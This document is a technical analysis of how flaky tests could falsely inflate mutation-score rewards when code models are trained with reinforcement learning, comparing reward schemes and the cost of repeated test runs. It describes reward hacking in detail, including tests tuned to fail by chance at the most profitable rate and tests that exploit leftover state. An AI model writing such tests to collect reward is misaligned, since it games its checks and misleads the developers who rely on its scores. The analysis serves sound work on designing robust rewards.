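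A planted fault, or mutant, can also make a stable test flaky. In *Test Flimsiness*, Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites of 28 Python projects 12,000 times each on the original code. They then planted 300 mutants in each project, running the suite 100 times on 100 of them and 10 times on the rest. They looked for tests that had never failed on the original code but both passed and failed on the same mutant. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that 58 of the 8,400 mutants (0.7%) made at least one stable test flaky. These mutants came from 15 of the projects, although two projects accounted for most of the affected tests.

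One of their examples comes from cylc-flow, a program for managing workflows. A test checks that a command lists items in alphabetical order. The planted fault removes the last part of some names before sorting, so different names can tie. Tied names then appear in whatever order the file system returns them, and the test fails only on some runs.

For this kind of test, p₁ is zero and p₂ is not, so running it on the reference implementation will never reveal that it is flaky. But the resulting kill isn't false in the sense used here, because the mutant's sorting is broken and the test detects this on some runs. The mutant's score is unreliable, which adds noise to the reward, but a model can't earn that reward with a test that detects nothing.

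### Equivalent mutants

Every recorded kill of an equivalent mutant is false, so in principle a scoring program should leave such mutants out. Cordy and Papadakis give the formula for the mutation score as

|K| / (|M| − |E|),

where |K| is the number of killed mutants, |M| the number of all mutants and |E| the number of equivalent ones. In practice, no program can recognise every equivalent mutant, and the simpler score |K| / |M| is common. Cordy and Papadakis use it in their own experiments. With false kills, the full formula can even exceed 100%, because an equivalent mutant can enter the count of kills while the denominator leaves it out.

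Suppose 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent and the score is |K| / |M|. A perfect sound suite scores 0.90, so a model that has learned to write such suites can raise its score further only through false kills. If seven suites in a group of eight score 0.90 and a flaky test raises the eighth to 0.95, the average is 0.906. Under the simplified GRPO formula, the flaky suite gets an advantage of +0.044 and each of the seven perfect suites gets −0.006. Equivalent mutants could therefore increase the incentive for flakiness late in training, when few real kills are left to find.

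### Lucky coverage

Coverage doesn't depend on failures, so a test that fails by chance gains nothing from it. Chance can still raise the measured coverage if the test uses random inputs:

```python
def label(n):
    if n > 90:
        return "high"
    return "normal"

def test_label():
    n = random.randint(1, 100)
    assert label(n) in ("high", "normal")
```

`test_label` always passes, so it isn't flaky by the definition used here, and no pass-or-fail check will reject it. If another test already covers the "normal" branch, `test_label` adds the "high" branch to the measured coverage in one run out of ten.

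Averaged over many runs, the measurement is fair, because the test earns nothing in the nine runs out of ten when it misses the branch. The problem arises when developers select tests by a single measurement. If a model writes eight such tests and a filter keeps those that add coverage, the chance that at least one gets through is 57%. Any test that gets through still covers the branch only one time in ten. *Quantifying, Characterizing, and Mitigating Flakily Covered Program Elements* (Vysali, McIntosh and Adams, 2020) identifies the underlying assumption that covered code has the same value whichever test executes it, although some tests are more robust than others.

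Coverage also varies in tests with no random inputs. Shi and colleagues recorded which statements each test executed in 30 open-source Java projects, over 17 runs. No test failed in any run, but 22% of the statements had at least one test that executed them in only some runs, and 16% of the tests executed at least one such statement. The variation affected 74% of the statements in cloudera.oryx, a client-server program, and none in cors-filter, which filters web addresses.

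One of the researchers' examples is a watchdog, a piece of code that waits for a task to finish and raises an alarm if it takes too long. If the task has already finished when the watchdog starts, the waiting loop never runs. The code is behaving correctly whether the loop runs or not. Of the nine tests that reached the loop, only four did so on all ten runs. A mutant planted in that loop can survive because the task happened to finish early.

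### Tests that should reproduce a bug

A test can also earn reward for failing on a real bug. The model receives a report of the bug and writes a test that should fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. The fixed code serves as the reference implementation, and the buggy code is the only mutant.

A test that detects nothing fails on the buggy code with probability *p* and passes on the fixed code with probability 1 − *p*, so it meets the condition with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The formula is the same as before, but the reward is now all or nothing. A test with *p* = 0.5 gets the full reward in a quarter of attempts. In a group of eight such tests, at least one earns it 90% of the time.

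A sound test will do better than that on an easy bug, but may not on a hard one. If a model's sound attempts reproduce a bug only 5% of the time, a test that ignores the bug report does better for any *p* between about 0.05 and 0.95.

Leftover state can guarantee the reward here too, but which tests benefit depends on the order of the two runs. If the fixed code runs first, `test_save_words` earns the reward by passing on it and then failing on the buggy code. If the buggy code runs first, the reward goes to a test that fails first and then passes, such as Pynguin's test that expected a file to exist already.

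### How much flakiness inflates real scores

Cordy and Papadakis measured the effect of chance failures with FlakiMe, a tool that lets a test finish and then makes it fail with a chosen probability. They applied it to the test suites of several Java projects and used PIT to compute each project's mutation score 100 times for every failure probability from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.01.

Injecting failures raised the score of JFreeChart, a charting library, from 33.12% to 49.71%, and that of Commons Lang, a library of utility functions, from 83.35% to 91.51%. Most of the increase came before the failure probability reached 5% to 10%.

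The researchers also drew 100 random samples from each project's tests, ranging in size from 10% to 90% of the suite. At a failure probability of 5%, the median increase ranged from 1.76 percentage points for Commons Lang to 4.87 for JFreeChart. They summarise the effect as 2% to 4%. In the abstract of the version they published in 2022, Cordy and Papadakis instead report an effect of 2% to 5% at a failure probability of 10%.

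These increases are far smaller than the figures for ten or thirty tests in the table above, even though the suites had many more tests, mainly because a flaky test in this experiment could kill only mutants in code that it executed. Real failures have usually already killed the mutants that many tests execute. Many of the surviving mutants are in code that few or no tests execute, so injected failures have little or no chance to kill them. Even when every test failed half the time, about half of Commons Lang's surviving mutants and three quarters of JFreeChart's still survived.

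The 2% to 4% is probably too high an estimate for natural flakiness. FlakiMe made every test flaky, whereas Gruber and colleagues found in a large count that only about 1% of developer-written Java tests were flaky. The injected failures were also independent. *Systemic Flakiness* criticises earlier studies of this kind, including the 2022 version of FlakiMe, for relying on simulated failures. If real failures cluster in the same runs, several flaky tests will often fail on the same mutant, and the extra failures won't raise the score. On the other hand, FlakiMe didn't simulate leftover state, which can produce far more false kills per test than random failures do.

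Shi and colleagues studied natural variation instead. They modified PIT to record whether a test had executed the mutated code, and argued that a failure shouldn't count as a kill if it hadn't. They marked a pair of test and mutant as unknown if the test had reached that code in an earlier run but didn't reach it with the mutant in place. A mutant was unknown if at least one of its pairs was unknown and no other test had both executed the mutated code and failed.

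Across the 30 projects, 9% of the 2.9 million pairs and 4% of the 66,518 mutants had unknown status. The overall mutation score would be 77.7% if all the unknown mutants survived and 82.0% if tests killed them all. The abstract describes this gap of about four points as variation between repeated executions, but both figures come from a single execution, with the unknown mutants counted in two different ways. The gap shows how uncertain the score was, but not how much false kills had raised it.

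The gap was much wider in some projects. It ran from 55.4% to 81.1% in cloudera.oryx and from 69.5% to 92.5% in commons-jxpath, while cors-filter had no gap. Shi and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because a test that behaved the same way in all their runs could still behave differently in another.

Their data also contain weak evidence of actual false kills. The unmodified PIT would have recorded a result even for the unknown pairs. When the researchers reran these pairs, 38% failed every time, 30% passed every time, and 32% gave mixed results. Since the tests had missed the planted fault at least once, some of these failures probably had another cause. However, the figures don't give a rate of false kills, because the researchers repeated a test until it reached the fault, so the results apparently include runs that reached it.

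Rerunning the tests with more separation between them reduced the number of unknown mutants from 2,866 to 591. Later repetitions under the same conditions resolved few pairs, but giving each mutant or each pair its own process resolved many more, which suggests that state left over from other runs caused a good part of the uncertainty. However, a pair took about 52 times as long to run in its own process.

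### From ordinary suites to optimised ones

The measurement of 2% to 4% in ordinary suites doesn't limit what a trained model could reach, because nobody wrote the suites in these experiments to collect false kills. Developers try to repair or delete flaky tests, so the flakiness left in their suites is what they failed to remove. Training favors whatever raises the reward. If flaky tests raise it, training could increase both their number and their failure probabilities, and those increases could mathematically take a suite's false score from 1% to above 90%.

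The ordinary suites' mutation scores also had less room to rise. The suites Shi and colleagues studied already killed nearly four fifths of their mutants, whereas the model that Huang and colleagues trained with Ockhamareto started with a mutation score of 14.5%. In the FlakiMe experiment, the project with the lower starting score also gained more.

The limit on FlakiMe's effect would also not apply to small functions. A large library's tests may leave much of its code unexecuted, but a single call to `distinct_words` executes the function's only line, so one flaky test has a chance of falsely killing every mutant of that function.

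Crediting tests individually increases the incentive to write flaky ones. In the example by Huang and colleagues, the first test kills 40 of 100 mutants, and the next kills only 2 of the remaining 60. If the second test instead detected nothing but failed at random with probability 0.3, it would kill an average of 12.6 of those 60, provided each mutant ran in its own process. The first test has already killed the easy mutants, so a sound test needs an unusual input to kill even a few more, whereas someone could write the flaky test without knowing anything about the function.

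The small effects in ordinary suites are still useful evidence because a model starts training by writing tests similar to ordinary ones. Suppose 0.3% of its tests are flaky, which is roughly what Berndt and colleagues found for GPT-4o's passing tests on SAP HANA. Even if each flaky test had the failure probability that earns the most reward, a suite of five tests would gain less than 0.4 percentage points on average from chance failures. Tests that make their own second run fail could add more, but only if the scoring program lets state persist between runs. At the start of training, nearly all the differences in reward between suites should therefore come from real kills, and training could reinforce flakiness only through rare lucky scores.

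## Do training and filtering schemes select flaky tests?

When developers filter tests, they keep the ones that score best, so one lucky score is enough for a flaky test to get through. In training, every score changes the model slightly, so a kind of flaky test becomes more common only if its lucky scores outweigh its unlucky ones.

### Average scores and lucky scores

Suppose a test detects nothing but fails with probability 0.1, and its failures are shared, meaning that in any one scoring it fails on all the mutants or on none. A test that needs a server would behave this way if the server sometimes went down after the reference check and stayed down. The test gets a perfect score when it passes on the reference implementation and then fails on every mutant, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Otherwise it scores zero, so its average score is 9%.

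Now suppose a developer generates 16 such tests, scores each one separately and keeps the best. The chance that at least one looks perfect is

1 − 0.91¹⁶ ≈ 0.78.

That test would beat a sound test that really kills 60% of the mutants.

If the test instead fails independently on each mutant, its average score is still 9%, but its scores vary much less. With 100 mutants, a test that passes the reference check kills about 10, and the best of 16 kills about 15, so a filter would rank any sound test that kills 20 above it. Filtering therefore favours flaky tests mainly when their failures are correlated across mutants.

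Training with the simplified GRPO formula would discourage both versions. Suppose one suite in a group of eight consists of the test with shared failures, and the other seven are sound and kill 30% of the mutants. With the mutation score as the reward, the flaky suite gets an advantage of +0.61 when it is lucky and −0.26 when it is not. It is lucky 9% of the time, so its average advantage is −0.18. Over many groups, this kind of GRPO favours the test with the higher average score, however high the other test's best score is.

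Many training methods depart from the simplified formula, though. *MIST-RL* uses a version of GRPO that also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. If seven suites have the same score and the eighth differs, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.6 or −2.6 whatever the size of the difference, so one false kill counts as much as fifty. In such a group, it matters how often a flaky suite beats the others, not by how much. Groups with nearly equal scores may become common late in training, when the model writes similar suites each time.

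### Rewards for newly killed mutants

The reward in *MIST-RL* applies to one test at a time and has three cases:

- If the test fails on the reference implementation, the model receives a fixed penalty.
- If the test passes but kills no mutant that earlier tests left alive, the model receives a redundancy penalty of 0.5 × e^(t/10), where *t* is the test's position in the suite.
- If the test passes and kills at least one new mutant, the model receives a reward that grows with the number of new kills, plus a small bonus for specific assertions.

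The redundancy penalty keeps suites short. Without it, the average suite grew from about 6 tests to 14. A sound test that detects nothing new always incurs the penalty, but a flaky test can often avoid it without detecting anything. Suppose 50 mutants are still alive and a useless test with *p* = 0.05 has passed its reference check. If it fails independently on each mutant, the chance that it kills at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

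Whether the flaky test is also worth its risk depends on the constants, and *MIST-RL* gives two sets. In its table of settings, the value of new kills is multiplied by 3, and a failure on the reference implementation loses 1 point. In its published algorithm, the multiplier is 1 and the failure loses 10 points. The following averages are for a useless test with *p* = 0.05 in fifth position. They assume a total of 100 mutants, a number at which the algorithm counts each kill double, and leave out the assertion bonus.

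| Mutants still alive | Multiplier 1, failure costs 10 | Multiplier 3, failure costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +4.2 | +14.1 |
| 5 | −0.6 | +0.8 |

A sound test that kills no new mutants gets −0.8 in all four cases, so the flaky test always does better. The model could also end the suite, which adds nothing to its score. With only five mutants left, ending the suite is better than adding the flaky test under one set of constants and worse under the other. With 50 left, even the larger failure penalty hardly discourages flakiness, because the average reward is highest when *p* is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 that would be best with no penalty.

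When a flaky test falsely kills a mutant, the algorithm removes that mutant from the pool, so a later, sound test that really detects the fault gets no credit for it. If the later test detects nothing else, it also incurs the redundancy penalty.

The position of a flaky test may matter too. According to the description of the reward, a suite ends as soon as one of its tests fails on the reference implementation, although the published algorithm continues to the next test. If the suite ends at the first failure, a flaky test near the beginning puts all later rewards at risk, while one at the end risks only its own penalty.

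The algorithm in *MIST-RL* runs each test once on the reference implementation and at most once on each mutant, and counts any failure on a mutant as a kill. The paper never mentions flaky tests. Its introduction describes test execution as deterministic, which would make repeated runs pointless.

### Rewards for whole suites

Ockhamareto computes a suite's quality as 0.2 × correctness + 0.8 × mutation score, so the amount a flaky test can gain depends on whether a test that failed on the reference implementation can still kill mutants. Huang and colleagues don't make clear whether such a test's kills count toward the suite's mutation score, but they give the test a penalty instead of individual credit for them.

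Failed tests probably don't add to the mutation score, and the calculations below assume they don't. If they did, a suite whose only test always fails would score 0.8, and training should have produced more and more failing tests. Instead, the share of passing tests rose from 27.6% to 68.8% on the benchmark of library functions.

A suite with one useless test then has an expected score of

0.2(1 − p) + 0.8(1 − p)p = (1 − p)(0.2 + 0.8p).

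The flaky test's expected reward is highest at *p* = 0.375, where it equals 0.3125. A sound test that catches no mutants gets 0.2 for passing, so flakiness raises the reward by more than half. A sound test that always passes on correct code needs a mutation score above about 14% to earn more than the flaky one.

The untrained model's suites had an average mutation score of 14.5% on the benchmark, and many of their tests failed. Putting both averages into the formula gives a score of about 0.17. Early in training, a useless flaky suite or a suite with one trivial test that always passes would often have outscored the rest of its group.

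After training, the same calculation gives an average of about 0.54, well above what one useless test can reach. But the trained model usually writes three tests. Three useless tests with *p* of about 0.43, whose failures are independent across tests and mutants, would have an expected score of 0.57. A suite that detects nothing can therefore have a slightly higher expected score than the trained model's average. The model wasn't necessarily close to discovering such suites, since it would have needed to write several tests that each fail almost half the time.

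Ockhamareto's bonus for unbeaten suites makes small differences matter more, because a suite loses it to any rival that is equal on quality or brevity and better on the other. If all eight suites have three tests and the same quality, they all get the bonus. If one of them then gains a single false kill out of 100 mutants, it beats the other seven on quality and matches them on length, so they lose the bonus, which is at least 0.15 with the default settings. That suite's advantage is then about 0.14, compared with 0.007 from the false kill alone.

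The bonus works against a flaky suite when the flaky test fails on the reference implementation, because that failure lowers the suite's quality. But a test that rarely fails will usually pass its one reference run, and it then has many chances to fail on the mutants.

Huang and colleagues list nondeterminism as a possible source of wrong mutation scores. They ran all tests in a standard container with fixed versions of Python and its libraries. They also rescored a random subset of tasks and got identical scores.

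The second scoring is useful evidence. Suppose a suite contains a useless test with *p* = 0.05, and there are 50 mutants that only this test might kill. Even if the test passes the reference check both times, the two scorings will give the same number of false kills only about one time in five. If many suites had contained such tests, a second scoring would almost certainly have revealed them.

Huang and colleagues don't give details that determine how much the check rules out, including the size of the subset and whether the suites came from a trained model. If they rescored 100 tasks, identical results would still allow for unstable scores in up to about 3% of tasks, at 95% confidence. Fixing the Python version also doesn't fix the hash seed, the clock or the machine's load.

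Rescoring from a clean start would not reveal leftover state either. `test_save_words` passes once and then fails because of the file it created. If all runs for a suite shared one container, a suite containing only this test would get the maximum quality score of 1.0 every time it was scored. Huang and colleagues don't explain what the runs share, but scoring a suite takes about one second, so a new container for every mutant seems unlikely.

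### Tests scored on generated programs

Some training methods replace mutants with programs written by a language model. *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) describes UTRL, a method that trains a test generator and a code generator against each other. The test generator receives a "discrimination reward" for revealing faults. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the training still depends on a reference program.

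A test that passes on the reference program and fails by chance on a generated one appears to reveal a fault. The false-kill formula therefore still applies, with generated programs in place of mutants, if the test runs once on each program. As the code generator improves during training, more of its programs are correct, and no sound test can fail on a correct program, just as none can fail on an equivalent mutant. If the reward also counts failures on correct programs, chance failures could make up a larger share of the remaining reward. This is a conjecture about the design that no measurement supports yet.

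*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) describes a reward that largely removes the incentive to write flaky tests, although the paper doesn't discuss them. In its method, CURE, a model writes 16 programs and 16 tests for each task, and every test runs on every program. Trusted tests that come with the task determine which programs are correct.

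A generated test that passes on all the correct programs earns one point for each wrong program it fails on. If it fails on any correct program, it earns nothing for failing on wrong programs and loses one point for each wrong program it passes on. The correct programs thus act as repeated reference checks.

Suppose there are *c* correct programs and *w* wrong ones, and a useless test fails independently with probability *p* on each. It passes on all the correct programs with probability (1 − p)ᶜ. Its expected reward works out as

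w × ((1 − p)ᶜ − (1 − p)).

With one correct program, the average reward is zero for any *p*. With two or more, it is negative for every flaky test. For example, with four correct programs and twelve wrong ones, a test with *p* = 0.3 loses 5.5 points on average. A useless test that always passes gets zero, so flakiness never helps on average.

This protection works only if at least one of the 16 programs is correct. If all are wrong, every test trivially passes on "all the correct programs", and an always-failing test would receive the highest reward unless the training code skips such tasks. These tasks were probably not rare, because before training, the smaller of the two standard models that Wang and colleagues used solved only 21.2% of contest problems on a single attempt, using problems from the same source as the training tasks.

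Leftover state could also defeat the protection, but only if the programs run in an unlikely order. In a shared container, `test_save_words` passes on the first program and fails on all the others. It gets the full reward only if exactly one program is correct and that program runs first.

Wang and colleagues derive their reward from a model in which a correct test always passes on correct code, which leaves flakiness out of the analysis. The reward's protection against flaky tests therefore seems to be a by-product. They wanted to punish wrong tests, and checking each test against several correct programs also catches many flaky ones.

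*Code-A1* (2026) rewards the test model for the share of its tests that are valid and for writing tests that are harder than earlier ones, meaning that the code model's programs pass them less often. Chance failures also lower the pass rate, so the reward can't distinguish a difficult test from a flaky one that got through validation. *Code-A1* also stores tests that the code model has failed and reuses them in later training, and one chance failure could be enough to add a flaky test to the store.

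In *ACE* (2026), the model that writes tests supplies only inputs, so it can't get an expected output wrong, as both models in the database study did when they expected a median absolute deviation of 250. Flakiness can still come from the programs, for instance if one runs close to a time limit.

### One run on the correct solution

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many generated tests a reference check rejects. It studied tasks in which a model must repair real software and earns a reward if the repair passes a test suite. On 14 of 49 tasks, at least one wrong repair passed. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 4 write extra tests to block the wrong repairs in 11 tasks that scored poorly in the audit.

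A language model first judged the new tests by reading them and reported success on 10 of the 11 tasks. When Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct solution, and the last could not run in its test file.

Rajan then added a reference check before the judge. Each new test ran on the correct solution, and if it failed, another test was requested. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. With this check and the retries, the procedure succeeded on 9 of the 11 tasks, according to the judge.

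Of the six failing tests from the first attempt, one imported a class in the wrong way, and another expected a function to decode special characters when it encodes them. These tests fail on every run, so such a check needs only one run to reject them. All six defects that Rajan names appear to be of this kind.

The 40 tests that passed may include flaky ones. A test with *p* = 0.05 passes a single check 95% of the time, and Rajan describes no repeated runs of the same test. Retrying also gives flaky tests more chances to pass. If a model proposed a test with *p* = 0.5 in each of three rounds, at least one copy would pass 87.5% of the time. The 65 rejected tests may also include some that would have passed on another run.

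This procedure doesn't reward flakiness, however. After the reference check, the judge reads the test to decide whether it would block the wrong repair, without running it on that repair, so a chance failure can't count as a success. Flaky tests become a problem if the extra tests are later used in the reward for a model that repairs software. A flaky test with *p* = 0.05 would then deny the reward to one in twenty correct repairs.

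Filters that serve human developers tend to screen for flakiness more carefully. *LLM-Based Test Generation* lists a stability check, alongside execution and coverage, for TestGen-LLM, a tool that extends existing test suites. Developers have a direct reason to want this check because they have to deal with flaky failures themselves.

### Why selection for flakiness may be weak in practice

Most of the functions in these benchmarks are deterministic. The worked example in *MIST-RL* is a function that decides whether rotating a list can sort it, and CURE trains on contest problems with fixed inputs and outputs. A test that calls such a function with a fixed input and checks the result gives the same answer every time. To make the test flaky, a model would have to add randomness to it, for example by including an assertion about a random number. That takes one line of code, but models are unlikely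 to write it before training has rewarded them for doing so.

Ockhamareto's training data has more opportunities for flaky tests because it contains about 10,500 Python library functions from real projects. Some of these functions probably use sets, files or the clock.

Training can also only reinforce what the model already writes. Suppose a model chooses between a flaky and a sound test, writes the flaky one with probability *x*, and receives average rewards of *F* and *S* for them. The average push that training gives towards the flaky test is proportional to

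x(1 − x)(F − S).

If *F* is larger than *S*, the push is positive, but it is tiny while *x* is small. At *x* = 0.003, roughly the flaky rate of GPT-4o's passing tests for SAP HANA, the push is 70 times weaker than at *x* = 0.3. Training also reinforces better inputs and more accurate expected values, which the model already produces far more often than flaky tests.

Still, the groups that GRPO compares may contain flaky tests. Huang and colleagues report that the untrained model wrote at least 12 tests per suite on average, so a group of eight suites would contain about 100 tests. At flaky rates between 0.07% and 0.3%, between 6% and 25% of groups would include at least one flaky test. The flaky rates come from database tests and may be too high for simple library functions. One flaky test also has little effect on the total for a suite of 12, although crediting tests individually would isolate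 its effect.

The published results suggest that the trained models learned to detect faults. With Ockhamareto, the first test in each suite killed an average of 33.3% of the mutants on its own. A flaky test that detects no faults can average at most 25% if its failure probability is the same in every run, so chance failures of this kind can't explain the whole score. Statement coverage, which a test can't increase by failing, also rose from 21.6% to 63.1%.

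The mutation scores themselves are weaker evidence, because Huang and colleagues used the same scoring program for training and evaluation. If it counted false kills during training, it also counted them on the benchmarks. This includes the benchmark that uses incorrect programs written by people instead of mutants, since a flaky test can fail on those by chance too.

*MIST-RL* includes a more independent test. It used generated test suites to choose one of ten candidate programs for each of 164 problems, preferring programs that passed the most suites. The choice was correct for 48.8% of the problems with the trained model's suites and 45.7% with those of the model it started from. Useless flaky tests would only add noise to this choice, so the result supports a real improvement. However, the gain was only five problems, whereas the mutation score had risen by 28.5 percentage points. Flakiness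 is only one possible reason for the difference. The mutants may not closely resemble the candidates' mistakes, and even the best possible choice would have been wrong for 30% of the problems.

The penalties for failing tests also help, but mostly against tests that fail often. A test with *p* = 0.05 avoids the penalty 19 times out of 20. A penalty that keeps the model close to its starting state is another restraint. Huang and colleagues expect theirs to prevent the model from exploiting the reward, while *MIST-RL* sets this penalty to zero.

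The incentive to write flaky tests could become stronger as training moves from small functions to whole repositories, where tests more often use servers, files and background threads. Tests that depend on leftover state would be the easiest loophole to learn, because they could earn the same high reward every time. A model would need to write only a few such tests before training began to favour them.

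No published experiment shows a model learning to write flaky tests for reward, but this is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because researchers have hardly looked for it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers on rewards for training models on software tasks. It describes rewards from running tests as deterministic and does not include flaky tests in its list of common failures in reward design. Neither *MIST-RL* nor Huang and colleagues report the share of flaky tests before and after training. If that share had risen from 0.3% to 3%, the only sign in the published results might be a slightly higher mutation score.

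## How many repeated runs catch a flaky test, and what do they cost?

If a scheme runs each test only once on the reference implementation, a flaky test gets through whenever it passes that run. Running each test more times makes this less likely, by an amount that depends on the number of runs and the test's failure probability *p*.

### The chance of seeing both results

Repeated runs expose a test as flaky once they include at least one pass and one failure. If the runs are independent, all *n* of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and all fail with probability pⁿ. Any other outcome is a mixture, so the chance of exposing the test is

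1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − pⁿ.

For the test of the distinct words, *p* is one half, so five runs in separate processes all pass one time in 32 and all fail one time in 32. The other 94% of the time, they give mixed results, which expose the test as flaky. A test that fails 10% of the time is much harder to catch, because it passes all five runs 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

| Failure probability *p* | 5 runs | 30 runs | 200 runs | 10,000 runs |
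|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 2% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 0.5% | 3% | 18% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 26% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 23% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 30 runs that Berndt and colleagues chose for their database tests therefore have a 99% chance of catching a test that fails 15% of the time. The test that compares a report's time stamp with the clock fails only about 2% of the time, so it would pass all 30 runs more than half the time.

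The formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*, so a test that fails 99% of the time is as hard to expose as flaky as one that fails 1% of the time. But a filter doesn't need both a pass and a failure to reject a test. If it rejects every test that fails at least once, it will almost always reject the one that fails 99% of the time, and only tests that rarely fail are likely to get through.

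Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, turn the calculation round and ask how many runs are needed to see at least one failure with probability *q*:

n ≥ ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p).

If a test has a small probability *p* of failing on each run, it takes roughly 3/*p* runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. A test that fails 10% of the time needs 29 runs, one that fails 1% of the time needs 299, and one that fails once in a thousand runs needs 2,995.

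### How rarely real flaky tests fail

Three large studies suggest which rows of the table matter. In *FlakeFlagger*, Alshammari, Morris and colleagues ran the test suites of 24 Java projects 10,000 times each, which took more than five years of computing time. They deleted the temporary files and restarted the machine after every run. They found 811 flaky tests among 22,245, or 3.6%.

More than a third of the flaky tests failed at most 10 times in 10,000 runs, and only about half failed more than 100 times. Assuming independent failures, the researchers estimated from these frequencies that 10 runs would have found 26% of the flaky tests, 100 runs 45%, and 1,000 runs 67%.

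The number of runs needed differed widely between projects. In alluxio, 10 runs would have found none of the 116 flaky tests, and 100 runs would have found 91% of them. In okhttp, even 1,000 runs would have found only 15 of 100 flaky tests. A number of runs that works well for one codebase may therefore find almost none of the flaky tests in another.

Even 10,000 runs missed flaky tests that other researchers had caught. Two earlier studies had reported 20 and 70 flaky tests, excluding order-dependent ones, in the same versions of some of these projects. Alshammari and colleagues saw only 10 of the 20 and 28 of the 70 fail intermittently. They checked the second study's logs and confirmed that the tests they had missed from that study were flaky.

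Before counting flaky tests written by EvoSuite and Pynguin, Gruber led a study of tests in ordinary Python projects, *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues, 2021). The team ran each of 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders. They found 7,571 flaky tests (0.86%). Of these, 59% were order-dependent, and 28% failed because of the machines or the installation of other software. The remaining 952 are closest to the chance failures in the formula.

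For those 952 tests, the researchers used the same detection formula, with an extra term for skipped runs. They estimated that:

- ten runs would find at most a third of them;
- finding 80% would take 110 runs on average, or 472 runs for 95% confidence;
- being 95% sure that a typical passing test is not flaky takes 170 runs.

A test that needs 170 runs has a *p* of about 0.017. Flaky tests in general probably have a lower *p*, because a study only includes the flaky tests that its own runs exposed. A test that fails once in a thousand runs would have had about an 82% chance of passing all 200 fixed-order runs.

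Kim and colleagues found much rarer failures. They ran the tests for each of 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, 10,000 times, using about 70 years of processor time. Of 27,026 distinct tests, 62 were flaky. The flaky tests had a median failure probability of 0.0009, so it takes about 3,300 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a typical one.

A failure probability estimated from only a few failures is also uncertain. If a test failed once in 10,000 runs, its true *p* could plausibly be as low as 0.000018. Kim and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a tester would need about 169,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing another failure.

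None of these studies used tests written by language models, and no one has published a similar distribution of failure probabilities for such tests. The examples in the database study suggest that the distribution could be different. A query without an ORDER BY clause may return rows in the wrong order quite often, whereas some of the flaky tests in a mature library remain because they failed too rarely for anyone to fix them.

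### Five runs at Meta

Developers can't run every new test thousands of times. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023) describes repeated runs as the most common way to detect flaky tests. It says that Microsoft and Google use them systematically, but that they are impractical for slow tests of whole systems. Studies before 2021 mostly used 5 to 100 runs.

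Five was also the number at Meta. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe TestGen-LLM, a tool that asks language models to add tests to existing test classes for the Instagram and Facebook apps. A test class is a group of related tests in one file. Each new test has to clear three filters:

1. It must build, meaning that the compiler accepts it as part of the app.
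2. It must pass on the current code, five times out of five.
3. It must execute at least one line that no existing test executes.

The tool discards any test that fails its first run, even though the test may have found a bug, because it can't distinguish a bug from a wrong expected value. The researchers considered the overhead of the four further runs low because the tests are small.

In a trial on 86 test classes, 75% received at least one new test that built, 57% at least one that also passed reliably, and 25% at least one that also raised coverage. The abstract presents these numbers as shares of individual tests, but they are more plausibly shares of classes. When Meta's engineers later used the tool more widely, 1,321 of 32,531 attempts, or 4%, produced a test that passed all three filters. Engineers accepted 73% of the improvements the tool proposed.

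We can't tell from the published numbers how many tests were flaky because, as Berndt and colleagues point out, the tests that didn't pass reliably include those that failed all five times. The filter seems to work well against frequent failures and poorly against rare ones. Of the tests that pass their first run, we would expect only 6% to pass the next four if *p* = 0.5, but 66% if *p* = 0.1 and 92% if *p* = 0.02.

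For Meta's purpose, a flaky test that gets through is a nuisance to some engineer later. Failing doesn't help it get through, because the last filter measures coverage. When killing mutants earns reward, however, a flaky failure can be rewarded as a kill. A test that fails once in a thousand runs is nearly impossible to detect, but it also falsely kills only one mutant in a thousand. A scoring program can therefore tolerate many undetected flaky tests, as long as they earn little reward.

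### What a flaky test can still earn after several checks

If each test must pass *K* runs on the reference implementation instead of one, the expected false score of a useless test changes from p(1 − p) to

p(1 − p)ᴷ.

This is largest at p = 1/(K + 1), where the derivative is zero. The last column of the table is for ten useless tests that each fail with that probability, independently of one another.

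| Reference checks *K* | Most profitable *p* | False score of one test | False score of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 6.7% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 2% |

More checks reduce the reward a flaky test can earn, and the tests that earn the most are then ones that fail less often. With five checks, the reward for the test of the distinct words falls from 25% to 1.6%. The test that expects a shuffled list to change its order still earns 6.7%, because its *p* of one in six is the value that earns the most with five checks. The reward for the time-stamp test drops only from 2.0% to 1.8% with five checks, and to 1.1% with thirty.

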